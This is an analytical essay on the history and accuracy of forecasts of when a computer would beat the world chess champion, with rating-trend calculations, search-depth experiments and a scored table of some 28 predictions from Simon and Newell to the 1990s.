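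By the summer of 1990, Deep Thought had scored 50% in ten tournament games against grandmasters and 86% in fourteen against international masters. Its designers knew its weaknesses as well as any player did, but they didn't think those weaknesses would be decisive. They wrote that it "sees far but notices little" and admitted that commercial programs probably had better evaluation functions.

Hsu had another reason to discount what players told him. At the 1991 panel, he said that capable chess experts had revised Deep Thought's evaluation function several times with little improvement, and had occasionally made it worse. He thought the experts introduced their prejudices as well as their expertise, and he preferred to have the machine calculate the weight of each feature from a large collection of good games. If strong players couldn't say which features of a position a program should value,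 their objection that it valued the wrong ones was weaker.

In 1989 Winter described the disagreement better than most of the people involved in it. Either programmers would find a way to make computers judge long-term plans, or computers would become so good at analysing variations that their inability to plan would hardly matter. Players correctly saw that programs were making little progress on planning. But this supported a prediction of "never", or even "not for decades", only if better calculation could not be enough, and few of the sceptical players gave a reason for thinking that. Pachman tried to give one with his figure of 10,000 years. Engineers had evidence that calculation was improving quickly, though before 1996 none could be sure it would be enough against a world champion.

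### People who were both

Some forecasters were strong players who also worked on chess programs. Their predictions neither fell between those of the two groups nor agreed with each other. At least one of these should have happened if the groups differed because of what each could see.

Botvinnik, an electrical engineer as well as a world champion, spent years developing a program that he wanted to think like a master. *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* describes how his method looked for weaknesses in the opponent's position and organised attacks on them. It found the winning sacrifices in one of his own most famous games, which a leading program of the mid-1990s couldn't do, but it missed checkmates in two moves. When his colleagues added a special rule for that, it failed to take undefended pieces, and when they fixed that, something else went wrong. Botvinnik was used to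 explaining chess to people who could already see a mate in two. He was right that machines would become very strong, but his expertise led him to the approach that failed.

Berliner was world correspondence champion from 1965 to 1968. He was right to laugh at Simon and Newell's forecast in the 1950s, but the three-year forecast he made in early 1989 was too optimistic.

After his 1978 match, Levy dropped his view that a computer world champion belonged in science fiction and said, according to Standpoint, that "nothing would surprise me". In 1986 he extended a graph of the programs' ratings, which put them at the champion's level in 1994. Three years later, in Edmonton, he predicted 2014. He seems to have trusted his experience of beating programs more than his own graph. A computer beat the champion in 1997, three years after the graph's date and 17 years before the date he gave in Edmonton.

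Forecasters' views of what a champion program still needed seem to explain their dates better than their occupations do. Hsu and McCarthy thought that known methods on faster hardware could be enough, and both expected a program to beat the champion in the 1990s. Schaeffer thought that programs needed much better ways of using knowledge, and he expected a long wait even though he was a programmer. This explanation is tentative because only a few forecasters gave both a date and a reason.

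In 1989 Robert Hyatt gave 2000 as his estimate. When Whitley asked him in March 1993 whether he had changed it, he said between 2010 and 2020. Programs had kept getting stronger in the meantime, but Hyatt had spent a couple of years on a single problem in the evaluation function, the isolated passed pawn.

A passed pawn has no enemy pawns in its way and may become a queen. If it's also isolated, no other pawn can protect it, so pieces have to. Such a pawn can win the game or be lost. To judge which is likely, a program has to work out how long the opponent needs to bring pieces over to attack the pawn, and how much defending it would tie up the program's own pieces. Hyatt could usually decide this by looking at the board. Cray Blitz couldn't search far enough ahead to reach the point where both sides had moved all their pieces into place. In a tournament two weeks earlier, it created such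 a pawn from a solid position, and its pieces then got so tied up defending the pawn that it was lucky to draw. In other games it had won with the same kind of pawn.

Hyatt gave another example, of a program with a large bonus for placing a rook on the seventh rank. This is usually good because the rook attacks pawns there. In one game there were no pawns on that rank, but the program kept its rook there until it was too late to use it elsewhere. "Good rule, wrong circumstance," he wrote. He thought rules like these would get programs past masters and perhaps international masters, but not past Kasparov or Karpov.

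These are a chess player's objections, but Hyatt reached them by writing a program. Even if he was right about passed pawns, 2010 could still be much too late. He had shown only that programs didn't understand such positions, and a program can beat the champion without understanding them if it wins often enough in other positions. Hyatt knew this, and he allowed that tactics might become "nearly overwhelming" if Deep Blue managed to search 14 ply. He doubted that it would reach that depth, but he hoped its designers would succeed.

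## Forecasts drawn from trends in speed and ratings

Hyatt cared whether Deep Blue would reach 14 ply because programmers had a rule for converting search depth into playing strength. They could use it to estimate a machine's rating from its planned speed before anyone had built it. Other forecasters ignored how the machines worked and extended a line through the ratings of past programs. Unlike most opinions given at tournaments, both kinds of forecast came with steps that readers could check before the outcome was known.

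### From speed to rating points

A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so searching one ply deeper without pruning takes about 35 times as much work. Alpha-beta pruning roughly doubles the depth a program can reach, so the same increase in work adds two plies, and each ply multiplies the work by the square root of 35, or about 5.9. Hsu and colleagues put the figure at six.

A machine that is s times as fast can therefore search deeper by

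log s / log 6

plies in the same time. For a thousandfold speedup, that is 3/0.778, or nearly 3.9 plies. The rule of thumb in the 1980s was 200 rating points per ply, so the thousandfold speedup should add about 770 points, enough to lift a master past any human champion. Doubling the speed buys only 0.39 of a ply, or 77 points. In practice, that means the program finishes the extra ply on some moves and not on others.

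In the 1993 newsgroup discussion that Phelps and Whitley took part in, somebody suggested that a home chess program on a 100 MHz Pentium might beat Kasparov. Another reader, Richard Title, worked out that the new chip was about four times as fast as a 50 MHz 486, which isn't enough to search even one ply deeper, so a program rated 2400 would reach 2600 at best. Title thought a computer with a thousand processors would be more interesting.

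Under this rule, each doubling of speed adds the same number of points. If computers get faster by the same percentage every year, ratings should rise in a straight line, and a forecaster can extend the line without knowing anything about plies.

### Where the 200 points came from

*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) traces the practice of graphing playing strength against computing power to Gillogly and Newborn, who did so separately in 1978. Newborn compared the number of positions that different programs examined in three minutes with their tournament results. This comparison may not isolate the effect of speed, because a program on a faster computer may also have better programmers.

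Ken Thompson avoided the problem by having Belle play against itself, with one copy searching a ply deeper than the other. In 1982 he tested depths from 3 to 8 ply, with 20 games per match, and the deeper copy gained an average of 246 rating points per ply. A second experiment with Joe Condon in 1983 tested depths from 4 to 9 ply and found an average gain of 217 points. Other teams tried it with their own programs and found gains between 195 and 232 points. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (1997), Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues summed up the chess results as a score of roughly 80% for the deeper program. In Othello and checkers, extra plies had brought smaller and smaller benefits.

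Twenty games are too few to measure the rating gain from each extra ply of search. If a program scores 76% over 20 games, as a lead of 200 points predicts, its true lead could be anywhere from about 50 to 500 points. The gain per ply could have halved between shallow and deep searches without anyone noticing. Heinz reviewed all the published experiments and concluded that none had measured the gain reliably. He estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

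This may be why accounts of the Belle results disagree. Regan says the second experiment found diminishing returns beyond 7 ply, while Heinz sees only a slight hint of them, which could be due to chance.

Hyatt and Newborn (1997) had Hyatt's program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 ply each and recorded how often one more ply changed its choice of move. The rate hardly fell between 9 and 14 ply, staying at about 15% to 17%, and Hyatt and Newborn expected deeper searches to keep bringing significant improvement. But a program can switch between two equally good moves and gain nothing, so the result doesn't show how many rating points a ply was worth. The rate does fall when Crafty searches to 18 or 20 ply.

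Heinz ran the large experiment himself, using the commercial program Fritz 6. It played 14,650 games against copies of itself.

| Depths compared (ply) | Games | Score of the deeper copy | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 66.4% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 65.6% | 112 |
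| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 64.1% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 61.9% | 84 |

The deeper copy lost between 10% and 13% of its games at every depth. At greater depths it won less often and drew more, presumably because the shallower copy was already searching deeply enough to hold the position.

The returns from searching deeper did diminish, at least for Fritz 6, and even at shallow depths an extra ply added less than 200 rating points. Games between copies of one program also tend to exaggerate how much extra depth helps against people. Heinz published this three years after Deep Blue's match, so forecasters in 1990 had only the small experiments.

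### The Deep Thought team's 3400

In October 1990 Hsu and colleagues used the rule to predict the strength of their next machine. They now expected the thousand-chip design that Hsu had described in Orlando to examine over a billion positions per second, searching 14 or 15 ply deep in most positions and 30 to 60 in forcing lines.

Going from 750,000 positions per second to a billion is a 1,333-fold increase, which by the formula adds four plies of search, or 800 rating points. Deep Thought had been performing at just over 2600, so the new machine should play at about 3400, which its developers put at 500 points above Kasparov's record. They believed that with their other planned improvements it would beat him, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

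When asked, Kasparov conceded that such a machine might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He argued that the best players could prepare for a machine's weaknesses.

Regan recounts that Berliner and three colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. They played Hitech against itself at different depths and found that each extra ply added 195 rating points, close to the usual figure. But they warned that such projections had repeatedly turned out too high, and they thought greater depth without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Murray Campbell, one of the three colleagues, also helped write the Deep Thought team's article. Berliner's three-year forecast of early 1989 had been far more optimistic.

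Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, makes a more cautious version of the calculation, looking five years ahead from Deep Thought in 1990. It assumes a 30-fold gain from better chips and a 250-fold gain from about a thousand processors, giving 3.75 billion positions per second, more than the Deep Thought team planned. But it counts each doubling of speed above a rating of 2500 as only 40 points instead of the usual 77, so 13 doublings bring the machine to around 3000 rather than about 3500. Robinson also warns against the overconfidence that had led computer scientists to lose their bets with Levy.

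Deep Blue's speed and results show where the forecast of 3400 went wrong. In 1997 it searched 126 million positions per second, an eighth of the planned speed and 168 times Deep Thought's. That gain over Deep Thought should have added 2.9 plies and 570 points, for a rating of about 3170. Its score against Kasparov, who was rated 2820, suggests a rating of about 2880. Regan, using the quality of the moves instead of the results, estimates Deep Blue's rating in that match at 2850, plus or minus 190.

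The forecast was therefore about 520 points too high. The shortfall in speed accounts for about 230 of those points. The other 290 or so suggest that a ply was worth only about 100 points at this level, even if all the improvement since Deep Thought came from speed. Since Deep Blue also had a much better evaluation function, a ply was probably worth less than that. Six games are too few to be sure, but the estimate fits the gains of 84 to 118 points that Heinz later found beyond 8 ply.

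Deep Blue won anyway because the forecast left a wide margin for error on strength. It predicted a machine 500 points stronger than the champion, so a machine that fell 500 points short would still be his equal. The forecast had no such margin on the date, which was 1992, and the first match against Kasparov took place in 1996.

### Lines through past ratings

Levy's 1986 graph in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, which gave 1994, was simpler. It used program ratings from 1967 to 1985. According to Heinz, Levy plotted programs' best tournament performances against the years they achieved them. The method therefore needed no assumption about speed or the value of a ply.

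In his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would defeat the world champion by 1998, according to *'Human' machines*, a 1999 article in The Christian Science Monitor. The article describes his general method as working out what was likely to happen as microchips became more powerful. The 1997 match fulfilled the prediction, but a computer victory in 1992 would have fulfilled it too, because "by 1998" is a deadline.

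Anyone with two dated ratings can make a forecast like Levy's. The year when a program reaches the champion's level is

year of the last rating + (champion's rating − program's rating) / points gained per year

Mac Hack had a rating of 1239 after its first tournament in 1967, and Belle reached 2203 in 1983. That is a gain of 964 points in 16 years, or about 60 a year. Belle was still 617 points below Kasparov's 1997 rating of 2820. At the same rate, programs would close that gap in about ten years and reach his rating in 1993, a year before Levy's date.

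The answer depends on which ratings are used. The other two ratings for Mac Hack were 1400 and 1523. The champion's rating is also somewhat uncertain, because the programs had American ratings, which could be higher than international ones. Levy's American rating was about 150 points higher than his international one in 1978. The Deep Thought team's figures imply a rating of about 2900 for Kasparov, so the last column uses that.

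| Ratings used | Points per year | Reaches 2820 | Reaches 2900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Hack 1967 (1239), Chess 4.7 1978 (2030) | 72 | 1989 | 1990 |
| Mac Hack 1967 (1239), Belle 1983 (2203) | 60 | 1993 | 1995 |
| Mac Hack 1967 (1400), Belle 1983 (2203) | 50 | 1995 | 1997 |
| Mac Hack 1967 (1523), Belle 1983 (2203) | 43 | 1998 | 1999 |
| Chess 4.7 1978 (2030), Belle 1983 (2203) | 35 | 2001 | 2003 |
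| Belle 1983 (2203), Deep Thought 1990 (2552) | 50 | 1995 | 1997 |
| Mac Hack 1967 (1239), Deep Thought 1990 (2552) | 57 | 1995 | 1996 |

These dates run from 1989 to 2003, all within eight years of 1997, which is a respectable result for a method that needs only two numbers and a straight line. But choosing among three published ratings for one program moves the date by about five years, and the slope from 1978 to 1983 is half that of the preceding eleven years. A forecaster who quoted a single year from such a line without a range claimed far too much precision.

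An error in the most recent rating especially distorts a forecast, because it changes both the slope of the trend line and the number of points left to gain. If Belle's true strength in 1983 was 2100, the line from Mac Hack's 1239 reaches 2820 in 1996 instead of 1993.

The table also uses a champion's rating that nobody knew in the 1980s, but using Bobby Fischer's peak instead, which Regan gives as 2785, would move the dates by a year at most. A larger problem is that the line predicts when the ratings will be equal, which would give each side the same chance of winning a match. A slightly weaker machine might win before then, and an equally rated one might lose or never get a match.

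After Deep Blue's victory, Levy (1997) compared people's earlier guesses with two extrapolations, one based on positions examined per second and the other on rating points gained per year. By then he was using the trends to help judge whether Deep Blue was really stronger than Kasparov.

### Cheap machines and later ratings

The trend line also depends on which machines a forecaster follows. Belle had custom chess hardware, while the SSDF list covers programs that ordinary people could buy. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the list's first leader, in 1984, was the Novag Super Constellation, a chess computer with a 4 MHz processor and a rating of 1631.

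That was 572 points below Belle a year earlier.

At 50 to 60 points a year, a trend line starting at a rating of 1631 reaches 2820 between 2004 and 2008, about ten years after the lines that start from the strongest machines. The earlier dates were roughly right for Deep Blue's win in 1997, and the later ones for Deep Fritz's win at the end of 2006.

The SSDF list can also be used to test the method on later ratings. The top rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to Rybka's 2902 in 2006, or about 58 points a year. Extending that trend to 2020 gives 3711. AI Impacts reports an actual rating of 3558 for July 2020, which is 153 points, or about three years, behind the trend. The top rating had risen by only 47 points a year since 2006. An error of three years in fourteen is small for a technology forecast, though the SSDF's 100-point correction in 2000 affects the starting slope.

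AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps in the same list between 1984 and 2018. It assumed a straight-line trend and measured each jump in years of normal progress. No jump equalled ten years or more, and the largest one it reports, in 2008, equalled about four. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, calls the record "remarkably linear" over more than 30 years, although computing power was growing exponentially.

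The ratings in both graphs come mostly from the SSDF's list, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the list is right. AI Impacts took its ratings from Wikipedia without verifying them. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) took its figures up to 2019 from Chess.com, where someone had read them off a video.

The line can't continue forever, either. Regan points out that the best programs may already be good enough to draw some games against any opponent, even a perfect one. A program that could always draw one game in five would score at least 0.1 points per game, so by the Elo formula no opponent could earn a rating more than about 380 points higher from games against it.

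### How much came from hardware

The trend in chess ratings reflects both faster computers and better programs. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, tried to separate the two effects. She found that chess programs had improved by about 50 rating points a year over four decades. Her estimates of hardware's contribution varied widely, but they were consistent with hardware causing about half of the progress.

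Grace also found a mistake in an argument for the 200-point rule. Levy and Newborn had supported the rule by showing that the best programs gained about 200 points for each ply that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. This assumes that better software contributed nothing to the gain in those eleven years, which is hard to believe. Part of the gain must have come from software, so a ply was worth less than 200 points.

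Comparing Belle with Deep Thought gives a rough check. Belle examined 160,000 positions per second and Deep Thought 750,000, which is 4.7 times as many. By the formula, that increase adds 0.86 of a ply, or 172 rating points at 200 points per ply. The actual difference in their ratings was 349 points, so speed explains about half of it, and less if a ply was worth under 200 points.

The jump in 2008 shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of hardware and software. That year the SSDF moved some programs to a computer with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The average program gained 120 points. But the new program Deep Rybka 3 took the lead on the list at the same time, and it caused a large jump on other rating lists that hadn't changed their hardware.

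Running old and new programs on the same computer is a cleaner test. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares the 2013 and 2021 versions of the program Stockfish. Good home computers became about eight times as fast over those years. With eight times the computing power, the old version gained 189 points, and it needed 32 times as much to match the new one.

The post concludes that computing power explains 30% to 50% of progress by dividing the 189 points by the gap between the versions, which was 379 points on a list of many programs and 631 when Stockfish played itself. But the rating list compares programs on equal hardware, so the 379 points should be the gain from software alone. Total progress would then be 189 + 379 = 568 points, and hardware would account for a third of it. If the 631-point gap is also for equal hardware, hardware's share falls to 23%.

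Another experiment slowed down Stockfish 8, released in 2016, to see how it would have played on older computers. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that halving its computing power lowered its rating by only 14 points at the top of the range and by 335 at the bottom. No single number of points per doubling fits the whole range, and the commonly quoted 70 holds only somewhere in the middle.

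Stockfish 8 was still rated 2802 when it examined about 68,000 positions per move. Deep Blue could examine about 23 billion in three minutes, more than 300,000 times as many. This comparison is very rough, since the 2802 comes from games between programs and the two machines didn't search in the same way. By the post's estimate, Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1997 computer, whereas the programs people actually had didn't reach that level on ordinary computers until about 2006. Regan cites another test, in which a modern program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program on hardware fifty times as fast.

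Both Levy's line and the Deep Thought team's calculation depended on more than hardware. Levy's line assumed that programmers would keep finding improvements at the same rate and that somebody would keep paying for more computing power, because progress at the top came partly from higher spending as well as cheaper chips. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), a study of five fields including chess, finds that designers paid heavily to increase computing power faster than the underlying hardware improved. The parts for ChipTest, Deep Thought's predecessor, cost at most $1,000, and Deep Thought started with about $5,000. A machine with hundreds of custom chips needed funding from a company like IBM.

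### Why nobody could draw the line in 1957

When Simon and Newell made their forecast, there were no ratings from which to project a trend. Elo's system was not yet in use, and Mac Hack's first tournament was ten years away. Hsu and colleagues date the first program that could follow the rules of chess to 1958.

Later graphs can hide the lack of early ratings. A chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) starts at a rating of 800 in 1956 and rises to over 2700 in 1997. The first figure must be a later estimate, since no program had a rating in 1956. If Simon and Newell had known that starting point and the later pace of 50 points a year, they could have calculated that a program would reach 2820 in about 40 years, in 1996. At 40 points a year, another estimate that Grace reports, the date would have been 2006 or 2007.

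Simon and Newell couldn't have calculated a date from computer speed either. Shannon had shown how to work out how much more computation a deeper search takes, but nobody had measured how much stronger it made a program, and Thompson didn't publish his experiment on this until 1982. Without alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the computation by 35 instead of six, so a thousandfold speedup adds fewer than two plies. Simon and Newell were also counting on selective search, so knowing computer speeds would have helped them little.

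Comparing computers with the brain would have avoided the need for ratings, but a forecaster would have had to know how much of the brain's power a chess machine needed. Moravec calculated that chess machines became world-class when their processing power reached about 3% of a human brain's. He suggested that Kasparov might be able to apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 3%, and took the result as support for his method. But the 3% figure could be calculated only after the machines had caught up. A forecaster who had assumed that a machine needed the brain's full power would have predicted that machines would catch up about five doublings of processing power later than they did.

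No one could have drawn the first line in the table, from Mac Hack to Chess 4.7, until 1978, which was more than ten years after Simon and Newell's deadline.

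## Scoring the forecasts

Scoring a dated forecast takes a subtraction and a division. The signed error is the forecast year minus the year of the event, so a negative number means the forecast was too early. The division compares the actual wait with the predicted one:

ratio = (year of the event − year of the statement) / (forecast year − year of the statement)

A ratio of 2 means the event took twice as long as the forecaster expected. Below 1, it came sooner.

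Simon and Newell said in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion by 1967. Deep Blue won its match in 1997, so their error is 1967 − 1997 = −30 years, and the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait is 40/10 = 4. Measured against 2006, when programs were clearly stronger than any person, the error is −39 years and the ratio is 4.9. Simon made the factor of four well known. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an encyclopedia entry, repeats it but describes the forecast as a prediction that a computer would beat a grandmaster. Deep Thought did that in 1988, which would make the ratio 3.1.

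Levy's 1986 graph gave a date of 1994, which is 3 years early by the 1997 date and 12 years early by the 2006 date. Using the 1997 date, the milestone took 11 years rather than the forecast 8, a ratio of about 1.4.

The mean answer in the 1989 Edmonton survey was 2005, which is mediocre or excellent depending on which event it is scored against. It is 8 years later than the first date (1997) and 1 year earlier than the second (2006). The predicted wait was 16 years and the actual wait was 8 or 17, so the ratio of actual to predicted wait is 0.5 or 1.06.

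The table covers forecasts of a computer champion that give a year or at least a limit. It excludes McCarthy's 1968 bet because that concerned a weaker player, Levy. McCarthy was 11 years early on the bet, with a ratio of 2.1. Three of the forecasters are new to this report. In the newsgroup discussion of March 1993, Matthew Phelps guessed that a computer would play at world champion level by early 1994, and Paul Hsieh said "1996 or so". López-Ortiz (1993) wrote in *Computer Chess*, a survey of the field from the University of Waterloo, that a computer should beat the champion by 2022.

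| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Error against 1997 | Error against 2006 | Ratio (1997) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | by 1967 | −30 | −39 | 4.0 |
| Newborn | 1982 | by 1987 | −10 | −19 | 3.0 |
| Valvo | 1982 | 1992 | −5 | −14 | 1.5 |
| Dan and Kathe Spracklen | 1982 | 1997 | 0 | −9 | 1.0 |
| Thompson | 1982 | after 2002 | over +5 | met | under 0.75 |
| Levy's graph | 1986 | 1994 | −3 | −12 | 1.4 |
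| Berliner | 1989 | by 1992 | −5 | −14 | 2.7 |
| Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | −3 | −12 | 1.6 |
| Kaufman | 1989 | 1995 | −2 | −11 | 1.3 |
| Edmonton median | 1989 | about 2000 | +3 | −6 | 0.7 |
| Hyatt | 1989 | 2000 | +3 | −6 | 0.7 |
| Edmonton mean | 1989 | 2005 | +8 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Levy's survey answer | 1989 | 2014 | +17 | +8 | 0.3 |
| Cahlander | 1989 | never | +29 so far | +20 so far | – |
| McCarthy | 1989 | by 1999 | met (+2) | −7 | 0.8 |
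| Adams | 1990 | by 1994 | −3 | −12 | 1.8 |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | by 1998 | met (+1) | −8 | 0.9 |
| Deep Thought team | 1990 | 1992 | −5 | −14 | 3.5 |
| Marsland | 1991 | by 2016 | met (+19) | met (+10) | 0.2 |
| Phelps | 1993 | 1994 | −3 | −12 | 4.0 |
| Hsieh | 1993 | 1996 | −1 | −10 | 1.3 |
| Eassa | 1993 | 2003 | +6 | −3 | 0.4 |
| Thorat | 1993 | 2008 | +11 | +2 | 0.3 |
| Hyatt, revised | 1993 | 2010–2020 | +13 to +23 | +4 to +14 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
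| Wedding | 1993 | 2020 | +23 | +14 | 0.1 |
| López-Ortiz | 1993 | by 2022 | met (+25) | met (+16) | 0.1 |
| Rubin | 1993 | never | +29 so far | +20 so far | – |
| Simon | 1994 | 1997 | 0 | −9 | 1.0 |

Marsland's forecast counts as met only on a generous reading, because nobody has played the 12-game match he specified. Measuring in whole years is also a little imprecise. The four 1982 forecasts appeared in the magazine's January issue, so the conversation probably took place in late 1981, which would change the Spracklens' error from zero to one year.

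### Deadlines, "after 2000" and "never"

"Within ten years" sets a deadline, which isn't necessarily the year the forecaster expected. If the event happens after the deadline, the error in the table is therefore a minimum. Simon and Newell may have expected a champion in 1963, which would make them 34 years early. If the event happens before the deadline, the gap doesn't mean the forecaster expected it too late. A cautious forecaster can make that gap as large as he likes by choosing a distant year, as with López-Ortiz's deadline, which was 25 years after the event.

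*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gave each of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI a single "median AI" date so that they could be compared and averaged. But if the forecaster gave only a deadline, the median is partly the scorer's guess. Using the deadline itself as the median can understate the error in a failed forecast, and it makes the predicted date in a successful one look too late.

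A forecast such as "after 2000" is hard to score because it has no upper limit. Thompson's "more than twenty years" was wrong by at least five years if the event was Deep Blue's match. It was right if the event was in 2006, but it would have been equally right if the event had come in 2150. For a range such as Hyatt's 2010–2020, the fairest single measure of error is the distance from the event to the nearer end of the range.

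A forecast of "never" gives no year to compare with the actual one, but it can be scored by counting the years in which it was wrong. Suppose someone had asked each forecaster every year whether a computer had beaten the champion yet, and the forecaster had answered from the forecast alone. Simon and Newell would have answered wrongly for 30 years, from 1967 until 1997, which is the size of their error in the table. Cahlander would have been right for eight years after the survey and wrong ever since. His total reaches 29 years in 2026, will match Simon and Newell's in 2027, and will keep growing after that.

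The Edmonton mean averages only the dates given by people who thought the event would happen. It leaves out answers of "never", so it is too early as a summary of all the forecasts.

The effect is large enough to change the Edmonton score. Suppose Cahlander was the only one of the 43 who gave no year, and the other 42 averaged 2005. Counting his answer as 2048, a mild reading of "never", moves the mean to 2006 and eliminates its one-year error against the 2006 date. Counting it as a later year would make the mean too late instead of too early.

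The newsgroup answers show the same thing on a smaller scale. If all seven are about a match, and Hyatt's range counts as 2015, they are 1994, 1996, 2003, 2008, 2015, 2020 and never. The mean of the six years is exactly 2006, the year of Kramnik's defeat, but it leaves out Rubin's "never". The median of all seven answers is 2008, and without "never" it falls between 2005 and 2006.

### Rankings that change with the event date

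Moving the event from 1997 to 2006 subtracts nine years from every signed error. This changes which of two forecasts is more accurate only if the midpoint between them lies between the two event dates. Levy's graph gave 1994 and his own judgement, in a survey answer, gave 2014, so their midpoint is 2004. The graph was more accurate for the 1997 date, with an error of 3 years against 17, but the survey answer was more accurate for the 2006 date, with an error of 8 years against 12.

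Scoring against 2006 instead of 1997 completely changes which single-year forecasts are closest. The Spracklens' forecast, Simon's 1994 forecast and Hsieh's are closest to 1997, while the Edmonton mean, Thorat's forecast and Eassa's are closest to 2006. Simon and Newell's forecast is the earliest by either date, and no choice of event would make it accurate.

The balance between optimists and pessimists also depends on the date used. With 1997 as the date of the event, 11 of the 28 forecasts were too early, 11 were too late (counting "never" as late), two were exact, and four correctly predicted that it would happen by a given date. With 2006, 19 were too early and only six too late. Only the second count supports the argument that computer scientists always expect too much too soon.

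The ratios produce a different list of the worst forecasts. Phelps was only three years early, but he expected a one-year wait and it took four, so his ratio equals Simon and Newell's. Against 2006, his ratio is 13 and the Deep Thought team's is 8. When the predicted wait is short, a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. For example, the Deep Thought team wrote "perhaps as soon as 1992", which sounds like the earliest likely date. If they expected 1993, their ratio against 1997 falls from 3.5 to 2.3.

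The choice between the two dates should depend on what each person predicted. Berliner said that a machine would be stronger than Kasparov, so −14 is a fairer score for him than −5. The right date for the Edmonton question is less clear. In a discussion that included Phelps, Whitley took the question to mean that the computer would be "demonstrably SUPERIOR" to the champion and have a higher performance rating. On that reading, the survey should be scored against 2006, and the mean did better than the median. Hyatt took the question to mean a match win. On that reading, the date is 1997 and the median did better.

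### Two forecasters who marked their own work

Soon after the 1997 match, Levy reviewed the previous two decades of predictions in an article called *Crystal Balls* and worked out who had been right or almost right, and by how much. He also scored his own forecasts, in which he had given two dates 20 years apart.

A two-decade period begins in 1977, so it leaves out Simon and Newell's forecast and the start of Levy's bet. Leaving out Simon and Newell lowers the average size of the early errors in the table, measured against 1997, from 6.4 years to 4.0. Levy had a good reason to start later, since nobody had useful ratings in 1957, but a review that starts in 1977 will make the field look better calibrated than its reputation suggests.

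In 1993, López-Ortiz expected Deep Thought's successor to reach the level of the world's top three players by 1998, and thought it might play and beat the champion in late 1995 at the earliest. Both were good forecasts. Kasparov met Deep Blue in February 1996, and Levy put the 1997 machine in the top four. López-Ortiz, who was unusually frank about his mistakes, went wrong by allowing up to 24 years between reaching the top three and beating the champion.

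After the 1997 match he gave two reasons for being surprised. Books of annotated games had led him to believe that grandmasters rarely made simple mistakes, but computers checking those games found more such mistakes than he expected. He also hadn't considered that the programmers would try much harder once the championship was close. The first reason is more useful to other forecasters because it concerns how well a program needed to play, which he had overestimated, rather than the machine itself.

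In his comments on the result, López-Ortiz also predicted that Kasparov would not lose before the end of the century if he had access to the machine's games against other grandmasters. In that case, he thought the Deep Blue team might win between 2000 and 2010. The 1993 article did not include this condition and assumed only that the developers wouldn't get tired of chess and that human play wouldn't improve much.

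Kasparov didn't have the recent games in 1997, so the match didn't test the conditional forecast. Kramnik had a copy of the program before his matches in 2002, which he drew, and 2006, which he lost. López-Ortiz cited the draw as support, and it is better support than Simon had for his "alibi", since the later matches met the condition. But Kramnik was a different player facing a newer program, so his results can't show how Kasparov would have done in 1997 with Deep Blue's recent games.

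López-Ortiz also repeated a colleague's half-serious joke that 40 years of research had only shortened the prediction from ten years to three. The joke fits Berliner and the Deep Thought team, but not the field as a whole. The most common prediction in 1982 and the Edmonton median in 1989 were both about 2000, so the expected wait fell from about 18 years to 11, as it should with a sensible forecast.

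### One event and 28 forecasts

All the errors in the table are measured from the same event, so a different date for that event would change them all. Better programmers might have produced a champion program several years earlier, since a study cited in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* found that a modern program could have reached Kasparov's level on a 1994 home computer. Without IBM's money, the first match win might well have come between 2002 and 2006. Forecasts of 1994 and 2005 both fall within the range of dates when the win could easily have happened, so the difference between their scores is partly luck.

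The forecasts aren't independent. Simon, Levy, Hsu and Hyatt each appear twice, and the Edmonton mean includes four people who also have their own rows. Most of the others read the same journals and watched the same tournaments, so adding more names from the same circle wouldn't add much evidence. Muehlhauser found a similar problem in a collection of general AI forecasts, about 70% of which came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists and the people one interviewer had contacted.

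Selection is probably a worse problem. People remember Simon and Newell because they were famous and badly wrong, while hardly anyone quotes the unnamed programmers who said "about 2000". Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* includes 29 AI forecasts, but only false ones with expired deadlines qualify, so its failure rate is 100% by design. The list states that it isn't a census. Even a correct forecast can be listed among the failures. AGIRecord's *kurzweil-1990* says that Kurzweil was right about chess, but explains under "Why it is considered incorrect" that he had combined the claim with others that failed.

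Some famous failed forecasts may never have been made. Muehlhauser describes a 1970 Life article which reported that Marvin Minsky, an MIT computer scientist, had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Byte's story that McCarthy and Michie predicted a computer world chess champion by 1978 is similarly doubtful. Including it would add a 19-year error from a forecast they probably never made.

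Forecasting also gets easier as the event approaches. A forecast made in 1990 could be at most seven years early. The Deep Thought team's error of five years was much smaller than Simon and Newell's 30, but someone who said "next year" in 1990 would have been only six years early. Similarly, anyone who said "in ten years" between 1984 and 1990 would have been within three years of the match. McCarthy's success in 1989 is therefore weak evidence of foresight, especially since he had also said ten years in 1968.

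Being close to the event didn't help everyone. Hyatt's forecast was less accurate in 1993 than in 1989, at least when measured against the 1997 date. Coding Horror's *Chess* reports that Sonas still believed, after the drawn matches of 2003, that computers would never consistently defeat the best players.

### Methods and people

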